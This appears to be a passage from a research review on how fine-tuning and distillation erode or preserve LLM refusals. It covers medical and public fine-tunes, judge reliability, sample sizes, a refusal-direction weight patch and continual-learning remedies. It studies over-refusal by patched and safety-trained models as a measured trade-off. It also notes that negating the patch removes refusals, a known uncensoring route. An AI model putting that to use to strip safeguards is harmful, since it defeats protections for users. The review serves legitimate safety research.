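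Alibaba used a newer recipe to make Qwen3 8B. It distilled a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, partly on text that the student wrote itself (on-policy distillation). Like the R1 students, Qwen3 8B skipped reinforcement learning, but it refused more often than they did in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests. This shows that a small model can refuse fairly reliably without its own round of reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that on-policy distillation made the difference, because the two recipes also differ in teacher, data and starting model.

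The best evidence on the most recent models comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. They included Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, whose developers routinely use distillation in training. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as an instruction to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

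Among 45 open models, newer and larger ones broke the principles less often. A model one standard deviation newer than average had a violation rate about 13 percentage points lower at the same size. A model one standard deviation larger had a rate about 10 points lower at the same age. The spread of distillation has evidently not stopped open models from getting safer. But the survey doesn't compare the new models with undistilled versions, and they might have been safer still without distillation.

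### Medical models

The same survey paired each of 14 medical models with a general model from the same family. Seven of the medical models broke the principles less often than the general models they were paired with. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

Some model families became safer and others less safe, which the average doesn't show. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, were safer than their general counterparts. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe than theirs. Google's MedGemma was less safe than Gemma 3 at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. The developers used different data and methods, so we can't tell from the survey why some models improved.

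Many of the general models had little safety to lose, like TinyLlama in Paramkusham's experiment. All 17 Llama models in the survey broke the principles in more than 60% of cases, averaging 80.7%. The small average change is therefore weak evidence that medical training is harmless.

Nakao and Takemoto also tried reminding the 17 least safe models, in their prompts, to behave responsibly. The models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the 4B MedGemma refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make it useless as a robot controller.

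A test in Japanese gave a more consistent result. For *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful medical requests based on 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association and turned them into conversations that start innocently and escalate over three turns. They used 2,345 of these conversations to compare the two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. Two language models scored every response from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

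| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Both medical models were less safe than the models they came from, and the larger one's safety score fell further. The larger model still scored slightly higher than the smaller one because it had started higher. Like the cybersecurity experiment, this counts against the idea that small models are especially fragile, although two pairs of models is a very small sample.

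The scoring looks reliable enough for this comparison. The two scorers often disagreed about single responses (a correlation of 0.64), but their average scores for whole models were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). The weakness of the medical models also appeared in English, so testing in Japanese doesn't explain it. The results may differ from the robot survey's because a gradual escalation gives a model several chances to go along with a bad request, whereas the robot received a single blunt order.

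A hospital also needs to know whether a medical model still performs well when a patient's story is confusing. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared Qwen3 8B with a medically fine-tuned version, using a clean and a difficult form of each clinical case. In one set of 40 cases, for example, the patient in the difficult form denied drinking although the blood tests pointed to alcohol.

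The medical version of Qwen3 8B did worse than the original on two tests of medical safety, neither of which measured refusals. It changed its correct judgement in 50% of the contradictory cases, compared with 27% for the original. In another 40 cases, the researchers changed only the patient's sex, age or place of residence. The medical version's judgements stayed consistent in 67.5% of these cases, compared with 85% for the original.

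The samples are small, however. In the contradictory cases, the medical version changed 14 of 28 correct judgements and the original about 9 of 33. A simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.07, and the same is roughly true for consistency between patients. Shen and colleagues report stronger statistics, but those compare each model with its own clean cases or the medical version with much larger models. They also write that the medical version did worse on every safety measure, though it did slightly better at extracting facts from emotional stories, where both versions scored close to zero. The evidence suggests a loss, but one test with cases from a single hospital doesn't establish it.

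### An audit of public fine-tunes

Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face, and most such models don't come from companies. An organisation may adopt one without knowing how its maker trained it. To audit these models, Han and Takahashi, who work at a Japanese government research institute, began with 2,688 public models derived from four small ones, kept the well-documented ones and chose a varied selection by hand. Their main audit covers eight relatives of the Llama 3.2 1B chat model and four of Qwen3 1.7B.

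Each model received scores from 0 to 100 for safety, cybersecurity misuse, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability, based on 15 public benchmarks. The models in the Llama set scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model. That average includes the raw pre-trained Llama, which was not fine-tuned from the chat model. Without it, the average difference is 3.1 points.

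The true figure may be even lower. The audit also measured how much one weight matrix in a middle layer of each model differed from the same matrix in the chat model.

| Model | Purpose | Change in safety score | Difference in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Llama 3.2 1B | None (pre-trained only) | −17.5 | 18.3% |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with safety data | −14.2 | 18.3% |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | 18.3% |
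| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | 1.3% |
| CyberXP | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | 3.8% |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | 3.4% |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | 0.9% |
| Vikhr | Following instructions with reasoning | +6.2 | 2.4% |

Aegis-SFT-DPO, code-instruct and the raw model all differ from the chat model by exactly 18.3%, probably because the makers of the first two started from the raw model. Their fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, so nearly all of the 18.3% is the difference between the raw and chat models. If so, neither model had the chat model's safety training, and fine-tuning could not have weakened it. The other five models lost only 0.9 points on average, and their scores for cybersecurity misuse improved.

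The apparent loss of safety in the Llama set therefore comes mostly from models with a different starting point. An organisation choosing a model still has reason to be wary of Aegis-SFT-DPO, which is much less safe than the Llama chat model even though its maker trained it on safety data and documented doing so.

On average, the Qwen models scored 0.7 points higher on safety than the chat model. This gain came entirely from one model, which was trained to call software functions. Its safety score rose by 18.5 points, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 29.7 points, so much of the safety gain may come from indiscriminate refusal. The other three models lost 5.2 points on average, mostly because Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5. Judging by the name of one of its datasets, Sushi-Coder's training included answers written by Anthropic's Claude.

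All four Qwen models accepted fewer harmless requests than the chat model, by 20 points on average. One of them, DynaGuard, is designed to check whether text breaks a set of rules, so it may have returned verdicts instead of answers. The audit found little evidence that a rotated refusal direction is a sign of lost safety. Sushi-Coder's refusal direction was almost identical to the chat model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

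The audit's main weakness is its labelling. Three language models each gave every response one of two labels, such as "refusal" or "accept", and the majority decided. In a check of about 276,000 responses, all three agreed on only 22.4%, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen by coin toss. Deliberately uncensored models should have scored clearly lower than the models they came from, but the Llama one scored only 1.9 points below its chat model. Differences of a few points in this audit are therefore weak evidence of a change in safety.

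Every model ran with the same long instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Lyu and colleagues found that adding a safety prompt after fine-tuning can restore much of a model's caution, so the same models might be less cautious in an application without such a prompt.

### The audit's patch

Han and Takahashi also built a patch that makes fine-tuned models refuse more without any further training. They send harmful and harmless prompts to the original chat model, average its activations for each group at every layer, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $v$ much like the refusal direction. They then change certain weight matrices in that layer of the fine-tuned model:

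$$W' = W + \lambda\,v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

The patch multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along $v$ by $1 + \lambda$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For small models, $\lambda$ is 0.2, so if a request produces an output of strength 5 along this direction, the patch raises it to 6. Calculating the directions takes a minute or two on one graphics processor, and the same patch works on every model from the same family. Like LoRA matrices, the patch is easy to attach and remove.

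The table shows the average scores of the fine-tuned models with and without the patch. For the two larger families, the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.4.

| Family | Safety: chat model | Fine-tuned | Patched | Harmless requests accepted: chat model | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
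| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

The patch raised safety above the chat model's level in every family, but the patched models also accepted fewer harmless requests. Acceptance fell by about 2 points in the small models and 7.6 in the largest. General ability hardly changed, except for a drop of 2.5 points in the largest models. Three of the eight Llama models had a lower average across the four scores with the patch than without it.

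A stronger version of the patch used one direction for all layers and set $\lambda$ to 1. It raised the safety score of the Qwen3 1.7B family to 77.0, but the models then accepted only 4.6% of harmless requests.

The choice of harmless prompts seems to cause part of the over-refusal. The standard patch used many prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, along with general knowledge questions. For two models that had reacted badly to this patch, the researchers replaced those prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions. Both models then accepted more harmless requests than they had without any patch, but the safety gain in one of them shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

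The patch's main result depends on the same unreliable labels as the audit. By the judges' majority vote, the patch made the small Llama models 8.5 points safer. When the researchers rescored nearly the same set of models with one judge at a time, one judge's scores showed a gain of 12.1 points and the other two showed a loss of 0.1. The researchers tested the patch only on fixed requests from the benchmarks that supplied the prompts for finding the directions, so its effect on unfamiliar requests or determined attackers is unknown.

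Publishing the directions also carries a risk, because setting $\lambda$ to −1 in the same formula removes the direction from the output, which is a known way of making uncensored models. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to review the patches for possible misuse before releasing them.

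## How the choice of test changes the result

Han and Takahashi's patch made small Llama models much safer by one judge's ratings, but two other judges' ratings showed no improvement. Many results on fine-tuning and distillation are just as sensitive to details of the test, so some of the disagreement between experiments may come from differences in measurement rather than in the models.

### The same training, repeated

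*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examined how far a safety score moves when the whole experiment is repeated. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, leaving out safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Together with the models trained on their own answers, this produced 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint then answered the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, and the benchmark's classifier counted how many it fulfilled.

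Two Llama models trained for four passes through Dolly, differing only in their random seed, fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. This gap, the widest in the experiment, came from tests at a temperature of 0.7, where a model picks its tokens partly at random, instead of 0, where it always picks the most likely one. Scores also varied when the team gave the same model the same requests five times, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the starting models. When asked for insults about Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama scolded the user on one attempt and wrote a xenophobic tirade on another.

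On average, the Llama models fulfilled more requests at the higher temperature. But the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

Every open model trained on the original answers became substantially more harmful than its starting model, whatever the seed. It is less clear what this means for safety training, because the paper calls both starting models instruction-tuned but links to the raw pre-trained versions. If the links are correct, the models had little safety training to lose, though the spread between seeds is still informative.

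Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it fulfilled fewer harmful requests afterwards. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself. But some of the harmful answers the model still gave were nastier than anything from the starting model, including a threat to kill the reader for voting.

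### Who or what scores the answers

The cheapest scoring method is keyword matching, which Paramkusham used. It searches responses for stock refusal phrases and depends on their exact wording, so it missed refusals containing a curly apostrophe and made the legal models look unsafe.

Classifier models read the whole answer. SORRY-Bench's classifier agreed with human labels at 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a classifier can mislabel answers unlike those it was trained on. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, and the model then began to answer harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe, even though a single letter gives no practical help with such a request. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B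 and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B.

A keyword matcher would make the same mistake, because a single letter contains no refusal phrase. This might help explain why two experiments with the same medical exam questions gave opposite results, if one counted stray letters as failures to refuse.

Scoring methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Llama Guard checks whether an answer is harmful, while SORRY-Bench's classifier checks whether the model complied. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, its harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data while its compliance rose. The choice of requests also mattered. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection.

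Many researchers now use a general language model to judge whether answers are harmful, and give it written instructions on what counts as harm. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of these instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to score the same set of six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Most of the variation came from surface wording, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

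Much of the variation came from copyright requests. Rewording the instructions changed their harmful rate by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category, so results should vary less in a test without copyright requests. Zhang didn't compare the results from each wording with human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was most accurate.

The style of an answer can also affect whether a judge rates it as harmful. Zhang cites an experiment in which the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points after small changes in style. If fine-tuning changes only the style of a model's answers, a judge's ratings could therefore wrongly show a change in safety.

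Researchers usually check automatic scores against the judgement of human experts, but experts are expensive. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), clinicians checked a sample of a model judge's labels for answers to patients and agreed with 88.8% of them (kappa 0.73). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The judge looks useful for finding large differences, but an 11% disagreement rate is high when the change is only three points.

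### Answering without helping

Small models often answer a harmful request without giving any usable help. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and half of those answers are usable. After fine-tuning, it answers 30%, but only a tenth of those answers are usable. If every answer counts as a success, the attack success rate has tripled, but the share of requests that produce usable help has fallen from 5% to 3%.

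Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama and a fine-tuned Mistral for insults to use on a relative at Easter dinner. Llama made a harmless remark about the economy, and Mistral wrote a list of obscene insults. SORRY-Bench's classifier counted both answers as fulfilling the request, but Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, scored Llama's answer 0.04 and Mistral's 0.90. Across the hate-speech requests, training on the Dolly dataset made Mistral's answers more toxic on average but changed the toxicity of Llama's much less, even though Llama was complying more often.

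A test can also err in the opposite direction. For example, the largest model distilled from R1 gave unsafe answers that were more helpful than those of its starting model. A test needs a separate score for how much an answer would help someone do harm.

### How many requests a test needs

Fifty requests can show that a very large difference exists, but they give only a rough idea of its size. If a model gives unsafe answers to a share $\hat p$ of $n$ requests, Wilson's formula gives the confidence interval

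$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. In Jahan and Sun's test, the student gave 43 unsafe answers out of 50 (86%, with an interval of 74% to 93%), and the untuned Llama gave 23 out of 50 (46%, with an interval of 33% to 60%). The difference is 40 points, with an interval of about 22 to 55 points.

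The teacher gave 33 unsafe answers, with an interval of 52% to 78%, which overlaps with the student's. But both models answered the same requests, and the student gave unsafe answers to the same 33 requests and to ten others. If the models were equally safe, the probability of all ten disagreements falling on the same side would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Comparing the models request by request shows a difference that is unclear from the separate intervals.

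Much larger tests are necessary for changes like the average rise of 3.3 points in Paramkusham's experiment, which used 200 requests. Llama 3.2 1B's starting rate of 8.5% in that experiment has an interval of 5% to 13%, which is wider than the change itself. If each model receives its own random set of requests, an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ requires about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

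requests per model.

| Unsafe answers before and after | Requests per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | 1,060 |
| 10% and 13% | 1,770 |
| 47% and 50% | 4,350 |

Giving both models the same requests reduces the number of requests needed. The test then needs roughly 7.85 times the share of requests on which the label changes, divided by the square of the net change. If 4% of answers go from safe to unsafe and 1% go the other way, about 440 requests are enough. If the shares are 7% and 4%, the test needs about 960.

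Adding requests to a test doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. The Llama models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of SORRY-Bench requests have intervals of 69% to 77% and 78% to 85%. Two researchers who had each trained one of these models could have concluded that their methods differed, even though the methods were identical. A nine-point range across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. With that much variation, detecting an average change of three points would take about 14 training runs, even if each test were perfectly precise. Most of the models varied less, but many published comparisons rely on a single run.

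### The standards of a profession

General tests can't replace tests of safety in a model's specific domain. A small model may be too incompetent to help someone make a weapon, which protects people, but the same incompetence is dangerous when a patient asks about a dose.

In *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 1,800 requests that break the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, such as a request for ways a doctor could manipulate a patient into unnecessary surgery. GPT-4 wrote half and Llama 2 the other half, and 25 doctors checked samples. The researchers sent 900 of these requests and 330 general ones to several medical models, and GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

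| Requests | Range of average scores for medical models |
|---|---|
| General harms | 1.78–3.78 |
| Medical, written by GPT-4 | 1.90–2.98 |
| Medical, written by Llama 2 | 1.36–2.11 |

The requests GPT-4 wrote contained more medical jargon, which may be why models complied with them more often. The medical models did worse than general chat models on both kinds of harm. But Han and colleagues knew of no safety training in the medical models or the models they were built from, so the results don't show that medical training removed any.

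Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, built a similar test for law and finance from the professional codes of the American Bar Association and the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts. Including a medical part, the test has 2,635 requests, and three experts had to agree on each one. Several specialised legal and financial models were among the least safe of the 19 models tested. When asked how to leak a client's secrets to the press, the legal model DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messages and anonymous email. Hui and colleagues didn't compare the specialised models with their starting models, so these results also show how safe the finished products are, but not how fine-tuning affected their safety.

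Both benchmarks treat refusal as the safest response, but refusal doesn't always suit a professional. One TRIDENT request is about whether a doctor can withhold a negative test result. A doctor might ask that in good faith, and a useful model would explain the rules. A clinical model may be right to answer questions that a general chatbot refuses.

Paired questions can test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers similar harmless ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,539 pairs of political requests, each with one request that seeks manipulation and a harmless one on the same topic. In their experiments, training one version of Qwen3 8B cut its unsafe answers to broadly harmful requests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but raised its refusals of safe requests that sounded dangerous from 2% to 74%. Medical models can make both kinds of error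 too. In *CARES*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that many models answered subtly reworded harmful requests and refused safe ones with unusual phrasing.

### Answers that sound too certain

Models can also harm people by sounding sure when they should express doubt. Tests that contain only harmful requests can't detect this, because the fault appears in answers to ordinary questions.

In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) put 200 real patient questions to three medical models and three general ones. Three language models scored the answers for six kinds of risky language, such as dosing instructions and unhedged claims. The two groups had about the same overall scores. But two of the medical models, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, made more overconfident claims than the general models paired with them and mentioned high-risk drugs less often. The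 third, Med42, showed no significant change in overconfidence.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The pairs are only roughly matched, and one compares a medical Llama with a Microsoft Phi model. The judges also agreed poorly on overconfidence and high-risk drugs, the two categories behind the main finding. Their agreement was 0.19 on one and 0.31 on the other, where 1 is perfect.

A medical model can look safer on one test and less trustworthy on another. In Nakao and Takemoto's robot survey, the UltraMedical models broke ethical principles less often than their general counterparts. But *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version understood medical jargon less well than the general Llama 3.1 and was poorly calibrated, so its answers were harder to trust when it was highly confident. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80%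 of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

Distillation can make the student model overconfident when the teacher has information that the student lacks. In one form of self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct solution. Suppose the student gets a question right 40% of the time. With the solution, the teacher is nearly always right and reports 98% confidence. Training pushes the student to report 98% too, even though it won't have the solution when it answers a user.

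Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested two such methods on Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B, using science questions and tasks with software tools. The models' average stated confidence rose in every case. On the science questions, one method raised Qwen's confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%, but its accuracy rose much more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. The gap shrank in all the other cases too, which contradicts the paper's claim that distillation made overconfidence worse.

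The clearest damage was to Qwen's confidence on the tool tasks. Before training, a correct answer had a 39.6% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a wrong one, with ties counted as failures. After training with the same method, the chance fell to 8.5% because Qwen was nearly certain of almost every answer. Users could hardly tell good answers from bad ones by Qwen's stated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce replaced the teacher's confidence in the training data with the student's own success rate, Qwen's average confidence on these tasks came within a percentage point of its accuracy. This is good evidence that the copied confidence caused the problem.

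Similar training can remove doubt from a model's reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, used the 7B Qwen student of DeepSeek-R1. When solving maths problems, it used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" an average of 182.5 times per solution, but only 8.8 times when the prompt included the correct solution. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without the solution in the prompt and another on 800 written with it. On a competition maths test, the first copy scored 51.0% and the second 20.2%, compared with 54.8% before training. The answers written with the solution in the prompt were also about a sixth as long as the others, so the missing doubt may not explain the whole drop.

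These experiments cover the special case of teachers with privileged information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found hardly any tests of whether good calibration passes from a large teacher to a small student agent. Overconfidence can't all come from distillation. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested five models on clinical questions and found that they often stayed highly confident when necessary information was missing, especially the models with downloadable weights.

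### The minimum a convincing test would report

A convincing test of a specialised model would report at least:

- **The comparison.** The exact starting model, and the teacher if there was one, should answer the same requests as the finished model. The report should give the number of unsafe answers, the confidence intervals and how many labels changed in each direction.
- **Repeated training.** Five seeds give a rough idea of the spread. Fraser and colleagues also recommend publishing all the training settings and testing at every answering setting that users can change.
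- **The scoring.** This includes the judge's full instructions and its agreement with people on answers from the fine-tuned model itself.
- **The quality of the answers.** Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring coherence alongside safety. Accuracy on the intended task shows whether anyone would want to use the model.
- **Harmless requests.** The report should say how many the model refused, including ones that sound dangerous but are normal in its field.
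- **Ordinary questions from the field.** Practitioners should check at least a sample of the answers for dangerous advice and unjustified certainty.
- **The version people will use.** Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, warns that developers often test a model at full precision, then compress it and rarely test it again.

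## Experiments that try to keep or restore safety

A remedy for lost refusals can also test an explanation of the loss. If holding one factor constant during fine-tuning keeps a model safe, changes in that factor probably contributed to the loss. Some remedies are poor tests because they would work under many explanations. Adding refusals to the training data should help regardless of what caused the damage, and a remedy that stops a model from learning its new task will also stop it from forgetting much.

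### Adding refusals to the training data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. These examples paired questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers with safe replies from GPT-3.5, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or about 3% to 5% of the data, made the 7-billion-parameter model much less harmful without lowering its scores on general tests. With 2,000 examples, the model wrongly objected to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as one about killing weeds.

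These LLaMA models had no safety training before the experiment, so it shows how little data is needed to teach refusals but doesn't test how much is needed to preserve them. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained to refuse instructions.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) later tested which examples help most. They trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca instructions, adding 50 examples of one kind in each run. Refusals of harmful requests worked better than safe but compliant replies to them, and better than any reply to a harmless request. The researchers then compared random safety examples with refusals spread evenly over categories of harm. The table gives attack success rates on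 requests strengthened with jailbreaks.

| Safety examples added | Random examples | Refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped when examples were scarce, but the number of examples mattered much more. The advantage for refusals may also help explain why models became less safe when Paramkusham replayed preference data that consisted mostly of helpful answers.

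Developers rarely publish their safety training data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) therefore had each model generate a substitute by writing safety-related requests and answering them. A second model flagged the unsafe answers, and the researchers replaced those with safe ones. The resulting examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over five tasks, with this data and with two public safety datasets.

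| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models far more harmful, so a developer can't assume that a public collection of safety data will protect a model. Among the four, only OLMo 2's developers released the original safety data, which gave a rate of 0.6%, about the same as the self-written data.

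One of the five tasks was MedQA, the medical exam questions. Self-written data cut Llama's rate of harmful answers after training on this task from 4.8% to 0.7% and left its exam accuracy unchanged. Mistral's rate fell from 41.0% to 13.1%, but its exam accuracy also fell, from 56.9% to 52.7%. The experiment mainly measured harmful answers and task accuracy, which wouldn't reveal over-refusal.

Training a model on its own answers should change it less than training it on other people's, as the experiment with self-written Alpaca answers suggested. But the models also learned something new from the replaced answers. On one set of jailbreaks, Llama gave harmful answers 10.5% of the time before fine-tuning and less than 1% after maths training with the added data. Fang and colleagues' method therefore made Llama safer than it was before fine-tuning, which makes the method more useful but a weaker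 test of forgetting.

### Protecting the first few tokens

If refusals depend mainly on how an answer begins, protecting the beginning should be enough to keep them. Qi and colleagues tested this by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens. Their method works as follows for each token of a training answer:

1. Compute the probability that the model now gives to the token, and divide it by the probability that the starting model gave. Call the ratio $k$.
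2. Calculate a weight from $k$ and a strictness setting $\beta$:

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + k^{\beta}}$$

3. Multiply the token's ordinary gradient by $w$.
4. Add up the weighted gradients and update the model.

Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. At the start of training, $k$ is 1 and every token has its full weight. The weights then fall at different speeds.

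| Rise in the token's probability | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twofold | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Tenfold | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

Once the probability of a token near the beginning of the answer has risen tenfold, the model almost stops learning from that token but keeps learning from the rest. The next table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had an attack success rate of 1.5% before training.

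| Training data | Attack success: ordinary | With the limit | Task score: ordinary | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The limit reduced performance only slightly on the first two tasks. On maths, where the untrained model scored 25.5, it removed about a quarter of the improvement from training.

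A warm-up alone had worked almost as well for summaries and database queries, so the limit adds little to a warm-up when the data is harmless. The results with the limit therefore support the explanation based on first tokens less strongly than they first seem to. The limit made a much clearer difference with 100 openly harmful examples, where the rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

Qi and colleagues also tried making refusals less shallow before any further fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to break off and refuse. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Later training on harmful data could still make the model unsafe, but it lost less safety than the original when trained on harmless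 data, which is further evidence that shallow refusals are part of the problem.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a newer method that constrains particular tokens instead of positions. It selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the safety-trained and raw versions of Qwen2.5 7B when they respond to harmful questions.

### Methods from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on one task after another without forgetting. Alssum and colleagues adapted several of its methods. They safety-trained the raw version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, then trained it with LoRA on a new task. They tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and three methods that work quite differently.

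Dark experience replay saves some harmful requests before fine-tuning begins, together with the logits $z$ that the safe model produced for them. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the current model's logits on a saved request. This is close to soft-target distillation, with the model's earlier self as the teacher.

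Gradient projection, which the researchers call A-GEM, also saves safety examples but uses them only to check each update. If an update would make the model worse on those examples, the method removes the part that causes the harm. For example, if a model has two weights, training on the new task might change them by (3, −1), while training on the safety examples would change them by (0, 1). These changes conflict in the second weight, so the method changes the weights by (3, 0) instead.

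During fine-tuning, learning without forgetting penalises changes in the model's last-layer activations on the new task's prompts. It uses no safety examples.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths accuracy | Attack success after coding | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
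| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The learning without forgetting method is the fairest test of the forgetting explanation, because it doesn't train the model to refuse. Keeping the activations steady on maths problems was enough to preserve most refusals of harmful requests. However, the model scored 4.4 points lower in maths than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, so part of the benefit may come from learning less.

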